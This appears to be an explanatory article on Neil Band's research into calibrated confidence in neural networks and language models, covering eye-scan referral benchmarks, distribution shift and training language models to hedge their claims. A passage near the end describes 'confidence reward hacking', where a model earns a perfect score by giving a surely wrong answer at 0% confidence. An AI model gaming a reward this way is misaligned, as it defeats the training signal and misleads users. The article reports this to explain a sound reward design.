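# Neil Band's work on uncertainty benchmarks and calibrated confidence in language models

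## Neil Band's research and the problem of overconfident models

Neil Band is a machine learning researcher and doctoral student at Stanford University. Much of his work concerns overconfidence, the tendency of neural networks to assign high probabilities to wrong answers. For example, a network that classifies medical scans outputs a probability with each label, and a doctor who sees 97% will reasonably act on it. If labels with that number are right only 80% of the time, the doctor will trust them too much, which can harm patients. The problem is harder with language models because they write whole paragraphs in which true and invented claims sound equally confident. Band worked on image classifiers and other predictors at Oxford between 2020 and 2022, and turned to language models at Stanford.

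### Education and aims

Band grew up in Omaha, Nebraska, and graduated from Harvard in 2020 with a degree in computer science and economics. *Rhodes Scholar digs into deep learning*, a profile from Harvard's engineering school (SEAS), traces his interest in neural networks to a roommate's epileptic seizure. Band looked into wearable seizure detectors afterwards and learned that the most popular one was known for overheating and burning skin. He blamed an algorithm that was too demanding for such a small device. He then worked with Stratos Idreos, a Harvard computer scientist who studies data systems, to research neural networks that need less computing time and memory. He planned to work on speeding up drug discovery at Oxford, where he was going on a Rhodes Scholarship.

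Neil Band took a research master's in the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group (OATML) under Yarin Gal. OATML's page *Neil Band* lists five papers from those years, and four of them (the RETINA Benchmark, Shifts, Uncertainty Baselines and Plex) deal with measuring or improving the reliability of a model's uncertainty. He then began a PhD at Stanford under Tatsunori Hashimoto and Tengyu Ma, where he led the 2024 work on linguistic calibration, a way of training a language model to state its confidence in words. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (Thrush, Park and colleagues, April 2026), which Band co-authored, still lists Stanford as his affiliation.

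In *Neil Band*, an undated Stanford Engineering profile, Band says, "I want to give machine learning models more humility." His idea is that large language models already contain a good deal of common sense and general reasoning ability, which researchers could use to make the models' predictions more robust and less overconfident. He cares most about uses in healthcare, energy and climate change.

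### Two papers on how models store and use data

Band also recalls in the Stanford Engineering profile that Idreos once described neural networks to him as data structures, which store data and give access to it. That description helps explain two of Band's papers that do not deal with confidence directly.

An ordinary neural network compresses its training data into parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and then makes each prediction from those parameters and a single input, without returning to the data. Kossen, Band and colleagues (2021) removed that restriction in *Self-Attention Between Datapoints*. Their Non-Parametric Transformer takes a whole dataset as its input, laid out as a table with one row per datapoint and one column per attribute, and fills in the blank entries. It does so with attention, the operation that language models use to relate the words of a sentence, applied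 here to rows. Each row yields a "query" vector and a "key" vector. The more closely one row's query matches another row's key, the more the model draws on that other row when it updates the first. Layers of this attention between datapoints alternate with layers that relate the columns within a single row.

To check that the mechanism worked, the researchers gave the model protein data in which every row appeared twice, once with its target value hidden and once with it visible. The way to solve the task is to find the duplicate row and copy its value. The model's predictions had a 99.9% correlation with the correct values, and its root mean squared error was 0.44, against 3.62 for an ordinary network, which cannot consult the duplicate. When the researchers replaced the visible values with ones that were very unlikely given the rest of the row, the predictions changed to match, which confirmed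 that the model was copying.

The evidence is more mixed on real datasets, where rows have no duplicates. Kossen and colleagues scrambled all the other rows at test time to test how much the model relied on them. Its error on a set of yacht measurements rose by 52%, while its accuracy on breast cancer data did not change, which suggests that the model predicts from a row's own features when other rows don't help. The design also uses a lot of memory, with about 8,000 datapoints filling 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. The researchers thought that relations between datapoints might still hold on unfamiliar data, which would have connected the design to Band's other work at Oxford, but they left the idea for later study.

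Three years later, Band was working on more or less the reverse problem. He wanted to get the contents of a few documents into a model's parameters so that the model could work without the documents. Pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, does this inefficiently. A model needs hundreds or thousands of different versions of a fact to learn it, and a specialised textbook or a company's private files may state the fact only once. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) proposed having another language model restate the documents' facts in many different ways, then continuing pretraining on that text. Band and Zitong Yang were joint first authors, and the paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025.

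Their algorithm, EntiGraph, has two steps. First, a language model (GPT-4 in the experiments) lists the important entities in a document, such as people, places and concepts. Then, for each pair and each triple of entities, the same model gets the document again and is asked to analyse how those entities relate in it. The output is varied because each combination prompts a different text about the same source, and thirty entities make 435 pairs and 4,060 triples.

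EntiGraph turned 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), into 455 million tokens of synthetic text. The team continued pretraining Llama 3 8B, a fairly small open-weight model, on this text and then asked it 4,609 four-choice questions about the books without showing it the books. Accuracy rose from 39.49% to 56.22%, where blind guessing would score 25%. Training on the original 1.3 million tokens made the model worse. The team also tried plain paraphrases of the books and stopped producing them at 38 million tokens, by which point they clearly lagged behind EntiGraph. GPT-4 scored 51.30% without the books, so the result is hard to explain as merely a transfer of information about them already stored in GPT-4.

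EntiGraph adds no facts to the source, and Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to rearranging the facts already there. A book may connect A with B in one chapter and B with C in another, and a model trained on the book can learn both connections and still miss the one between A and C. An EntiGraph text about A and C states that connection directly. In the researchers' mathematical model of the process, accuracy rises as the texts cover more such pairs and levels off once they cover everything that follows from the source. Search alone still did better than EntiGraph training alone. The original Llama model reached 60.35% when a search system fetched passages from the books for it, and the EntiGraph-trained model with the same kind of search reached 62.60%. These figures come from *Synthetic continued pretraining*. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) presents the experiment again with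 the same two corpora, so it is not an independent replication.

Band's later co-authored work is still about training data. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) describes a way to add to pretraining text the unwritten reasoning that probably lay behind it. Thrush and colleagues trained a text generator by rewarding each text according to how much training on it would push another model towards a chosen property. In one demonstration, they trained the small language model GPT-2 on the generator's rewordings of Wikipedia articles, and this left a QR code in GPT-2's weights.

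### Calibration

An accuracy of 56.22% means that the EntiGraph-trained model still got about 2,000 of its 4,609 questions wrong, and a user can't tell from the percentage which answers those were. Open-ended writing has the same problem. When Yang and colleagues asked for longer summaries of the books from memory, the model trained on the raw text mostly added false claims, while the EntiGraph-trained model added more of the important true claims and a few more false ones. A reader without the book could not have told which claims were true. A confidence figure for each claim would help if it were reliable.

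A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated model makes a thousand claims at 70% confidence, about 700 of them are true. Calibration is measured over many claims, so a single wrong answer at 90% confidence does not show that a model is badly calibrated. A calibrated model gets about one in ten such answers wrong. A model is overconfident if its claims at 90% confidence are true less than 90% of the time. Underconfidence is also a problem, because people spend time checking answers they could have accepted.

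The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts a model's answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the number of answers overall. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

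Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It gives 100 answers a confidence of 90%, and 70 of them are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy in that group is 0.20. It gives the other 100 a confidence of 60%, and 60 are right, so the gap is zero. Each group holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. This average doesn't show that all of the calibration error comes from the answers given at 90% confidence, which a user is least likely to check.

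A low ECE also does not guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. The model in the example got 130 of 200 questions right, or 65%. If it had given every answer 65% confidence, its ECE would have been exactly 0, but its user could not have told which answers were more likely to be right. Another model might give 95% confidence on 100 questions and get 95 right, and give 35% on the other 100 and get 35 right. It would also have 130 correct answers and an ECE of 0, but its user could accept the confident half and check the rest. Calibration is therefore useful only if confidence also rises and falls with the model's chance of being right, which ECE does not measure.

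A smaller problem is that ECE depends on how the answers are grouped. If 100 answers given at 60% confidence are right 80% of the time, and 100 given at 80% confidence are right 60% of the time, each set shows a gap of 0.20 when grouped separately. When they are grouped together, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 70%, so the measured error is zero. Two ECE figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same grouping.

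### Distribution shift and the two kinds of uncertainty

A calibration figure also holds only for the kind of data on which it was measured. It may not hold under distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a network trained to identify birds from summer photographs may be right nine times in ten when it gives 90% confidence on other summer photographs. In winter, when many species have different plumage, it may be right only six times in ten and still give 90%. Nothing in the network's design forces its confidence to drop. A standard classifier turns its internal scores into probabilities that add up to one over the species on its list, and it does this for any image, including one of an unlisted species or one with no bird in it.

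Ideally, a model would warn users when an input lies outside what it has learned, which requires distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data itself. If a photograph is so blurred that it could show either of two species, more training won't settle which one it is, though a sharper photograph would. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. A sharp picture of a bird in unfamiliar plumage contains plenty of information, and more training examples would let the network use it. The same distinction applies to questions put to a language model. No one can know the result of tomorrow's coin toss, but a model that is unsure of a minor poet's birth year could learn it.

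A single probability cannot separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. A network that outputs 0.5 for "sparrow" might have been given a blurred sparrow or something unlike its training data. Comparing several networks can help. Suppose two networks trained on the same data output 0.9 and 0.1 for one image, and both output 0.5 for another. The average is 0.5 for both images. On the first image the networks disagree, which means that the training data did not settle the answer, and the uncertainty is largely epistemic. On the second, both networks rate the image as ambiguous, and the uncertainty is aleatoric.

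Entropy measures this uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question, it ranges from 0 bits (certain) to 1 bit (a fair coin). The entropy of the networks' averaged prediction is the total uncertainty. The average of their separate entropies is the aleatoric part, and the remainder is epistemic. Both images have a total of 1 bit. When the two networks predict 0.9 and 0.1, each has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, so the remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic and come from their disagreement. When both predict 0.5, each has an entropy of 1 bit, so the epistemic part is zero.

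Bayesian deep learning builds on this idea. Ordinary training ends with one setting of the parameters, although many other settings would fit the training data about as well. Bayesian methods keep a probability distribution over the settings, written $p(\theta \mid D)$ for parameters $\theta$ and training data $D$, and average the predictions of all of them:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

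Plausible networks should agree on inputs that resemble the training data and disagree on inputs that do not, so their disagreement can act as the missing warning. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network with millions of parameters, so researchers approximate it, for instance by training a few networks from different random starting points, or by running one network several times with different random parts switched off.

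The approximation is the weak point, because a handful of networks with the same blind spot will agree on a wrong answer. The theory does not rule this out, so researchers have to test whether disagreement really rises when a model is about to fail, using data that resemble the intended use. In 2021, Band and his co-authors wrote in an abstract that OATML reproduces that Bayesian deep learning had fallen short of its promise for safety-critical applications, and that researchers kept evaluating new methods on unrealistic test beds.

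## How to test whether a model knows when it is wrong

A hospital can use a network that sometimes misreads eye scans, provided that a doctor checks the scans it misreads. Doctors don't have time to check every scan, so the misread ones need to be among those the network is most uncertain about. In this arrangement, called selective prediction, the model answers the cases it is sure of and passes the rest to an expert. It is also a good test of uncertainty, because one can remove the most uncertain cases and check whether the model makes mistakes less often on the others.

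Band and Tim Rudner, both at Oxford, were joint first authors of *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022), which, with colleagues, built the RETINA Benchmark around this test. In the benchmark, neural networks examine photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can lead to blindness. Medical experts had graded each photograph from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage). The networks only have to predict whether the disease has reached grade 2, the point at which international guidelines recommend sending a patient to an eye specialist.

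### Referral step by step

The procedure has four steps:

1. The network estimates the probability of disease for each scan. The Bayesian methods average several estimates.
2. The researchers compute the entropy of that probability, which is highest at 50%.
3. They remove the scans with the highest entropy, as if sending them to a doctor. The share they remove is the referral rate.
4. They score the network on the scans that remain, and repeat this for every possible referral rate.

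The scores form a curve, which should rise as the rate increases. If a clinic's doctors can review 20% of patients, the curve shows how accurate the network will be on the other 80%. It also shows how many patients the doctors will have to see if the clinic needs 95% accuracy.

Band and colleagues used two scores, accuracy and AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUC is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher probability of disease than a randomly chosen healthy eye. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

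All the methods used the same image network, ResNet-50. The simplest was an ordinary network with one fixed set of parameters. Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of one network, and a deep ensemble of three networks are common approximations to Bayesian averaging. Mean-field variational inference replaces each parameter with a bell curve of plausible values and treats the curves as independent. There were also three related methods. The radial method changes how the network samples those values, the function-space method applies the Bayesian reasoning to the network's outputs, and the rank-1 method keeps distributions over only a few vectors that rescale the parameters. The researchers also built ensembles of three from each Bayesian method, for twelve methods in all. They tried at least 32 settings for each kind of model, then retrained it at the best setting with six random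 seeds.

### Severity Shift

Advanced retinopathy is rare, so a hospital may have few examples to train on. Some of its signs, such as bleeding into the eye, do not appear at earlier stages. The Severity Shift test trains the networks on 33,545 scans with at most moderate disease (grade 2), then evaluates them on 3,524 scans with severe or more advanced disease.

Referring cases to a doctor worked fairly well. Monte Carlo dropout identified 86.4% of the severe cases with no referral, 99.5% of those remaining at 50% referral, and all of those remaining at 70%. The ordinary network identified 74.4%, 93.2% and 98.6%. Band and colleagues concluded that accounting for epistemic uncertainty can improve reliability. The support for this is thin, because dropout started out 12 points more accurate and would have had fewer errors left under any referral scheme. The deep ensemble also captures epistemic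 uncertainty, but at 50% referral it did worse than the ordinary network, as did the four variational methods other than dropout.

Every one of the 3,524 scans in this test shows disease, so a program that answered "diseased" to everything with complete confidence would score 100% at every referral rate. Accuracy on this set is therefore the share of diseased scans that the network catches, and it does not count false alarms. Calculating AUC requires healthy eyes for comparison, so the researchers added the severe scans to the ordinary test set. The ordinary network's AUC then rose from 82.0% to 86.3%. The healthy eyes were the same in both calculations, so the rise means only that severe disease is easier to tell from a healthy eye than moderate disease is.

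### Country Shift

In the Country Shift test, the networks train on 35,126 scans from the United States and face 2,929 scans from India, which come from different patients and different cameras. The results for four of the methods, in per cent, were:

| Method | AUC, no referral | AUC, 50% | AUC, 70% | Accuracy, no referral | Accuracy, 50% | Accuracy, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.2 | 80.1 | 55.4 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 85.4 |
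| Monte Carlo dropout | 94.0 | 87.4 | 65.3 | 86.8 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.2 | 91.2 | 67.4 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 90.1 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 91.4 | 93.8 | 93.0 | 84.1 | 92.1 | 92.7 |

Without referral, the ordinary network did better on Indian scans than on American ones, with an AUC of 92.2% compared with 87.4%. Nearly every method met the British National Health Service's minimum standard for automated diagnosis on the Indian scans, but only the dropout methods met it on the American ones. With referral, the ordinary network's AUC fell to 80.1% and then to 55.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

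AUC without referral could not reveal this problem, because it depends only on the order of the probabilities, while referral depends on how far each one is from 50%. Suppose a network gives 90 healthy eyes a 30% probability of disease, 100 diseased eyes 70%, and another 10 healthy eyes 99%. A diseased eye ranks above a healthy one in 90% of pairs, so the AUC is 90%, and the network classifies 95% of the eyes correctly. But its 190 correct predictions are also its least certain, so referral sends those scans to the doctor first and leaves the ten misclassified scans to the network.

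The figures don't quite fit Band and colleagues' conclusion from the falling AUC that the uncertainty was no better than random referral. Random referral would leave AUC and accuracy about where they started. Monte Carlo dropout's AUC fell from 94.0% to 65.3%, which is much worse than random, but its accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.2%, which is slightly better. Accuracy rose for all twelve methods at 50% referral, and at 70% it was still above its starting point for every method except the ordinary network.

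Accuracy and AUC can diverge because referral changes the mix of scans. If a network keeps 85 diseased eyes and 15 healthy ones and gives each a 99% probability of disease, its accuracy is 85% and its AUC is 50%. Something similar probably happened to the ordinary network. A third score in the paper, the area under the precision–recall curve, drops sharply when few of the remaining eyes are diseased and the ranking is near chance. The ordinary network scored 89.7% on this measure without referral and averaged 92.3% over all referral rates. This suggests that it kept mostly diseased eyes, and that its remaining errors were mostly healthy eyes it confidently called diseased.

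Accuracy is the better guide to what a clinic would experience, because it counts the wrong diagnoses that no doctor would check. At 70% referral, Monte Carlo dropout kept about 880 Indian scans and misread about 104 of them. A random selection of the same size would have contained about 116 errors, so using dropout's uncertainty to choose which 2,050 patients to refer would have avoided only about 12. On American scans, the same referral rate cut dropout's error rate from 9.1% to 1.9%. For mean-field variational inference, referral more than halved the error rate on Indian scans, from 15.9% to 7.3%. The American results would not have led anyone to choose that method, since its AUC there was among the lowest, at 83.3%.

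To investigate the failure, the researchers used entropy to tell Indian scans from American ones. Most methods did worse than guessing, and the ordinary network's AUC was 37.6%, which means it was usually more certain about the unfamiliar scans. The share of patients at each grade also differs between the two countries, so the researchers resampled the Indian scans to match the American proportions. Referral still worked much worse than on American scans. The cameras, the patients or something else could explain the remaining gap, but the test cannot separate them because they all changed together.

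The ranking of methods is also fragile. Smoothing the images slightly less raised the deep ensemble's AUC at 70% referral from 67.4% to 82.2%, a bigger change than many of the gaps between methods. For the main results, the team chose each method's settings without any Indian scans, but they also tried choosing them using 733 Indian scans that the networks did not train on. This raised the radial ensemble's accuracy, averaged over referral rates, from 80.8% to 94.6%, the best of all the methods, while the deep ensemble's barely changed. A clinic with a few hundred labelled scans of its own would do well to run this check before trusting any method.

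### Weather, translation and traffic

Like the work on eye scans, much of the earlier research on uncertainty had used images. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) assembled three larger tasks, mostly from the services of the Russian technology company Yandex. Band is one of the paper's sixteen authors.

In the weather task, models predict the temperature and type of precipitation at a given place and time. They are trained on tropical, dry and mild climates, then tested on snowy and polar ones. In the translation task, models translate from English to Russian. The training text comes mostly from news and parliaments, while the test sentences come from Reddit and are full of slang and misspellings. In the third task, models use five seconds of traffic data from around a self-driving car to predict where the other vehicles will go in the next five. The training scenes are from Moscow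 in dry weather, and the unfamiliar scenes are from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. Performance dropped on the unfamiliar data in all three tasks. For example, an ensemble's accuracy on precipitation fell from 68.2% to 46.7%.

Malinin and colleagues scored uncertainty with an error-retention curve. They replaced the model's predictions with the true answers, starting with the most uncertain, and tracked the error over the whole dataset. A smaller area under the curve is better. RETINA drops referred cases from the score, but this method counts them as correct, which is closer to measuring a hospital and its doctors as one system. However, a model can get a smaller area just by being more accurate, even if its uncertainty estimates are no better.

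In the weather results, total uncertainty was best at finding errors, while epistemic uncertainty, which the paper calls knowledge uncertainty, was best at finding shifted data, by a much wider margin. On precipitation, total uncertainty scored 58.2% at picking out errors, against 57.0% for the best measure of knowledge uncertainty. At telling shifted data from familiar data, the best measure of knowledge uncertainty had an AUC of 83.7%, against 66.8% for the best measure of total uncertainty. It makes sense that total uncertainty is better at finding errors, since it includes how hard a case is, and a forecaster can get a hard case wrong even in a familiar climate. The paper made this comparison only on weather data.

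In the traffic task, uncertainty hardly detected the shift away from Moscow, with AUCs between 50.9% and 52.8% on the final test set. Malinin and colleagues suggest that traffic may be hard to predict everywhere. The uncertainty estimates were still useful for finding errors. The better five-model ensemble had an average position error of 1.08. Replacing its predictions in random order would give an area of about 0.54, while replacing them in order of uncertainty gave 0.26.

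### Tuned baselines and larger models

Comparisons like these depend on how much effort goes into each method. A researcher who spends weeks tuning a new method but runs the old one on its default settings will probably find that the new one does better. Nado, Band and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Baselines*, cite later re-examinations in which a simpler method often did best, because the original experiments had flaws or too little tuning. To address this, they built a shared code library of 83 baselines, covering 19 methods and 9 tasks. Each baseline is a complete experiment that others can copy and change. For the retinopathy task, the team ran two rounds of 50 tuning trials and published the results so that others could retune their own methods. The RETINA code became part of this library. Band is listed second on the paper, but most of the names after Nado's are in alphabetical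 order, so his position doesn't show how much he contributed.

By 2022, the more pressing question was whether large pretrained models had made these specialised methods unnecessary. Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *PLEX*, tested this with 10 types of task on 40 image and text datasets, covering uncertainty, performance on unfamiliar data, and learning from few examples. They also modified two pretrained models, one for images and one for text, by adding BatchEnsemble, an efficient form of ensemble whose members share most of their parameters. They gave the image model a final layer that estimates how noisy the labels are for each input, and the text model one that becomes less certain as an input moves away from the training data.

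The additions roughly halved the image models' calibration error on familiar data and cut it by about three percentage points on shifted data. Larger models also did better, and a larger single model tended to beat an ensemble of four smaller ones that used similar compute. How well an image model had fitted its pretraining data almost completely predicted its overall reliability score (an absolute correlation of 0.98), but the link was weaker for the uncertainty tasks alone (0.76). Better prediction therefore explains much of the improvement in the reliability score, but rather less of the improvement on the uncertainty tasks.

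Band and Rudner jointly led the design of Plex's RETINA experiments, and Band led their implementation. Pretraining did not help on American scans, where Plex reached 90.0% accuracy and the best ensemble from the RETINA paper reached 91.6%. On Indian scans, Tran and colleagues reported that Plex beat the best earlier ensemble on every measure, with 88.8% accuracy against 87.6%. However, the figures for that earlier ensemble match the RETINA paper's dropout ensemble, which was the best on American scans. The paper's function-space ensemble had already reached 88.9% on Indian scans. Plex still had a higher AUC than the function-space ensemble, 95.2% against 94.6%, but its lead was smaller than the reported comparison implied.

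Referral in India remained a problem. Plex averaged 90.4% accuracy across referral rates, compared with 89.5% for the same pretrained model without the additions. The rank-1 ensemble in the RETINA paper had scored 92.8% on what appears to be the same measure. For all the pretrained models, accuracy stopped rising steadily once referral passed a certain point, which Tran and colleagues put down to overconfidence about mistakes and underconfidence about correct answers. (Plex's appendix says that the Severity Shift models trained on mild disease at most. They would then have had no positive examples, so this is probably a slip.)

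### How researchers score referral now

The networks in these papers date from 2022 or earlier, so their rankings are a poor guide to current models, but the test is still in use. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), for instance, applies it to cervical screening. It ranks cases by the model's highest class probability, which it describes as the standard baseline. Any classifier can supply this number without Bayesian methods.

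Recent work usually describes the test in terms of coverage, the share of cases that the model keeps, and selective risk, the error rate among them. The common summary is the area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, computes it as

$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

where $R_k$ is the error rate among the $k$ most confident of $N$ predictions. Lower is better. Take four predictions, one of them wrong. If the wrong one is the least confident, the four error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the AURC is about 0.06. If it is the most confident, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is about 0.52. A random order would average 0.25. Band and colleagues had described random uncertainty as the worst possible case, but a model that is surest of its mistakes does worse.

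AURC has the same weakness as the error-retention area: a more accurate model gets a better score even if its uncertainty estimates are poor. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) corrects for this by subtracting the lowest AURC possible for a model with that many errors, so the remainder reflects only how badly the model ranks them. It also includes a newer measure, AUGRC, which counts accepted errors as a share of all cases, including those sent to the expert. Monte Carlo dropout's 11.8% error rate on the Indian scans it kept would become 3.5% when counted over all patients. The two measures ranked the malware methods in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

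A single average can also hide differences that matter to users. *Trust, or Don't Predict* (2025) argues that two models with the same AURC can make their errors at quite different levels of confidence. *ShiftGuard* partly addresses this by also reporting the error rate at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage. *UtilityBench* (2026), which deals with language models, proves that two systems can have the same error rate at *every* coverage and still differ in how serious their errors are, and that a score that accounts for seriousness can reverse the ranking. The same problem applies to RETINA, whose accuracy curve counts a missed case of sight-threatening disease and a false alarm as one error each.

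For language models, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) adds a more practical check. A user chooses an acceptable rate of false answers, such as 5%, and the system sets its threshold for answering accordingly. The check measures how far the actual rate on test questions is from the chosen one, averaged over a range of targets. According to the paper, this check is better than expected calibration error because a system that must keep its errors below 5% needs to be accurate at that threshold, which good average calibration does not ensure.

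## How to train a language model to state its confidence

A network that classifies eye scans makes one prediction per scan, so a single number can express its confidence. No single number can do this for a paragraph that makes several claims. A model writing a short biography, for example, may give a profession, a birth year, three employers and a prize, with good grounds for the profession and none for the prize. Some of these claims may be true and others false, so the biography as a whole isn't simply right or wrong either.

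Earlier work dealt with replies that make one claim, where a hedge has a single answer to apply to. Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, called a chatbot linguistically calibrated if the doubt or confidence in its wording matches the chance that its answer is correct. The chatbot they tested, BlenderBot, gave confident answers to 29.45% of a set of trivia questions, and only 14% of those answers were right. They then trained a second model to estimate, from the chatbot's internal representations, how likely each answer was to be correct. A finetuned version of the chatbot reworded the answer to match the estimate, for example as "I'm not sure, but my guess is Los Angeles."

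In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to whole paragraphs. They looked at the probabilities someone would arrive at after reading the text, instead of trying to assign a confidence to the text itself.

### Calibration through a reader

A user sends the model a query $q$, such as a request to write about a classic book whose young hero hides in an apple barrel on a ship. The model writes a text $z$. Later the user faces a question $x$, such as which book this is, with a true answer $y$. The reader is a function $f(x, z)$ that takes the question and the text and returns a probability for every possible answer.

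In this case the model that Band and his co-authors trained gave a 75% chance to *Treasure Island*, 15% to *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, 5% to *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* and 5% to some other book. Someone who takes the text literally will forecast those same probabilities. The right answer is *Treasure Island*, so the probability forecast for the right answer, written $f(x, z)_y$, is 0.75.

A language model is linguistically calibrated with respect to a reader if the forecasts the reader makes from its texts are calibrated. This definition turns calibrating prose into the familiar problem of calibrating a classifier, because it treats the reader as a classifier that takes a question and a paragraph as input. When the text contains only one claim, the definition reduces to the one Mielke and colleagues used.

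### Why calibrated forecasts help with decisions

Suppose a user can either answer a question or say "I don't know". A wrong answer loses 1 point, a right answer loses nothing, and abstaining loses 0.3 points. If the user's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering loses $1 - p$ points on average, which is less than 0.3 only when $p$ is above 70%, so the user should answer above 70% confidence and abstain below it.

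This rule works only if the confidence is calibrated. If a text leads the user to 90% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time, the user will answer, expecting an average loss of 0.1, but will lose 0.4 on average, more than the 0.3 lost by abstaining. Underconfidence also raises the loss, because a user who is 60% confident in answers that are right 90% of the time will abstain and lose 0.3 instead of 0.1.

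Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) worked out in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* what calibration guarantees to people making decisions like this. (Tengyu Ma, one of Band's PhD advisers, is an author of both papers.) They call a forecaster decision-calibrated for a set of loss functions if users with those losses can correctly compute the average loss of a decision rule from the forecasts alone. This gives users two guarantees. The first, "no regret", is that the rule that looks best according to the forecasts does at least as well, on average, as any rule suited to another loss in the set. For the user above, no other threshold would beat 70%. The second, accurate loss estimation, is that users know their average loss in advance. This is useful to a hospital, for example, which may never find out the true diagnosis of every patient.

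How many kinds of decision these guarantees cover depends on how strong the calibration is:

| Calibration of the reader | What has to hold | Decisions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | When the reader's top answer has 70%, it is right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level | Giving the top answer or abstaining, whatever abstaining costs between 0 and 1 |
| Classwise | The same, but for each possible answer separately, whether or not it is the top one | Accepting, rejecting or abstaining on one particular answer, with different costs for the two kinds of error |
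| Distribution | Among all cases with the same full forecast, the true answers occur in the forecast proportions | Any decision based on the forecast |

A doctor might read a note and forecast condition A at 60%, B at 30% and C at 10%. Confidence calibration means that A is right in 60% of such cases, but the other 40% could all be C. If the treatment for A is dangerous to patients with C, the doctor needs distribution calibration, which also requires B to be right in 30% of cases and C in 10%. Zhao and colleagues show that the data needed for this tend to grow exponentially with the number of possible answers, and an open question can have any string of words as its answer. Band and colleagues designed a reward whose maximum gives distribution calibration, but they measured only confidence calibration, using the expected calibration error of the reader's forecasts. Both kinds of calibration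 describe averages over many decisions, so neither guarantees anything about an individual patient.

### The reward

Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, whereas reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its outputs, needs a score for each paragraph. A proper scoring rule provides one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if forecasters can expect no higher score than the one they get by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. Band and his co-authors chose the logarithmic rule:

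$$R = \log f(x, z)_y$$

The reward is the natural logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the true answer. It is zero if the reader is certain and right, and negative otherwise. Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B, and A is right 75% of the time:

| Forecast for A | Score when A is right | Score when B is right | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
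| 75% | −0.29 | −1.39 | −0.56 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −4.61 | −1.16 |

If A is right 75% of the time, a forecast of 99% gains a little over a forecast of 75% when A is right and loses a lot when A is wrong. The logarithm matters because, if the reward were the probability on the true answer, forecasting 75% would earn 0.625 on average and forecasting 99% would earn 0.745, so training would push the model towards false certainty.

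The logarithmic score also favours better-informed predictions. Suppose the 75% is an average over two equally common kinds of question, with A right 95% of the time on one and 55% on the other. A model that distinguishes the two kinds and states 95% or 55% accordingly scores −0.44 on average, compared with −0.56 for a model that states 75% every time, although both are perfectly calibrated.

Band's reward depends on the probability that the reader assigns to the *true* answer. If the logarithmic rule instead scored only a model's stated confidence in a single answer, the model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, note that the logarithmic rule doesn't encourage correct answers in that setting, and Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions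 in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call the resulting behaviour confidence reward hacking. This doesn't work under Band's reward, because a paragraph about a wrong answer gives the reader no reason to put any probability on the right one.

### Summary distillation

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows some of the time, and a language model that has only been pretrained rarely gives estimates such as a 75% chance of something. The first stage of training, summary distillation, teaches the model to state such estimates. The team started from Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and took questions from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions with known answers. Another language model turned each question into a request for a paragraph.

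For each of 10,000 requests, Llama wrote eight different paragraphs. Claude 2, a commercial model from Anthropic, then combined the eight into one summary, turning the frequency of each claim into a statement of confidence. If six of the eight paragraphs named *Treasure Island*, the summary might give it a 75% chance. Claude did this claim by claim, so one summary could contain several levels of confidence, some as percentages and some in phrases such as "I am fairly certain". The team then finetuned Llama on the 10,000 pairs of request and summary. The finetuned model writes a hedged paragraph without needing the eight drafts or Claude.

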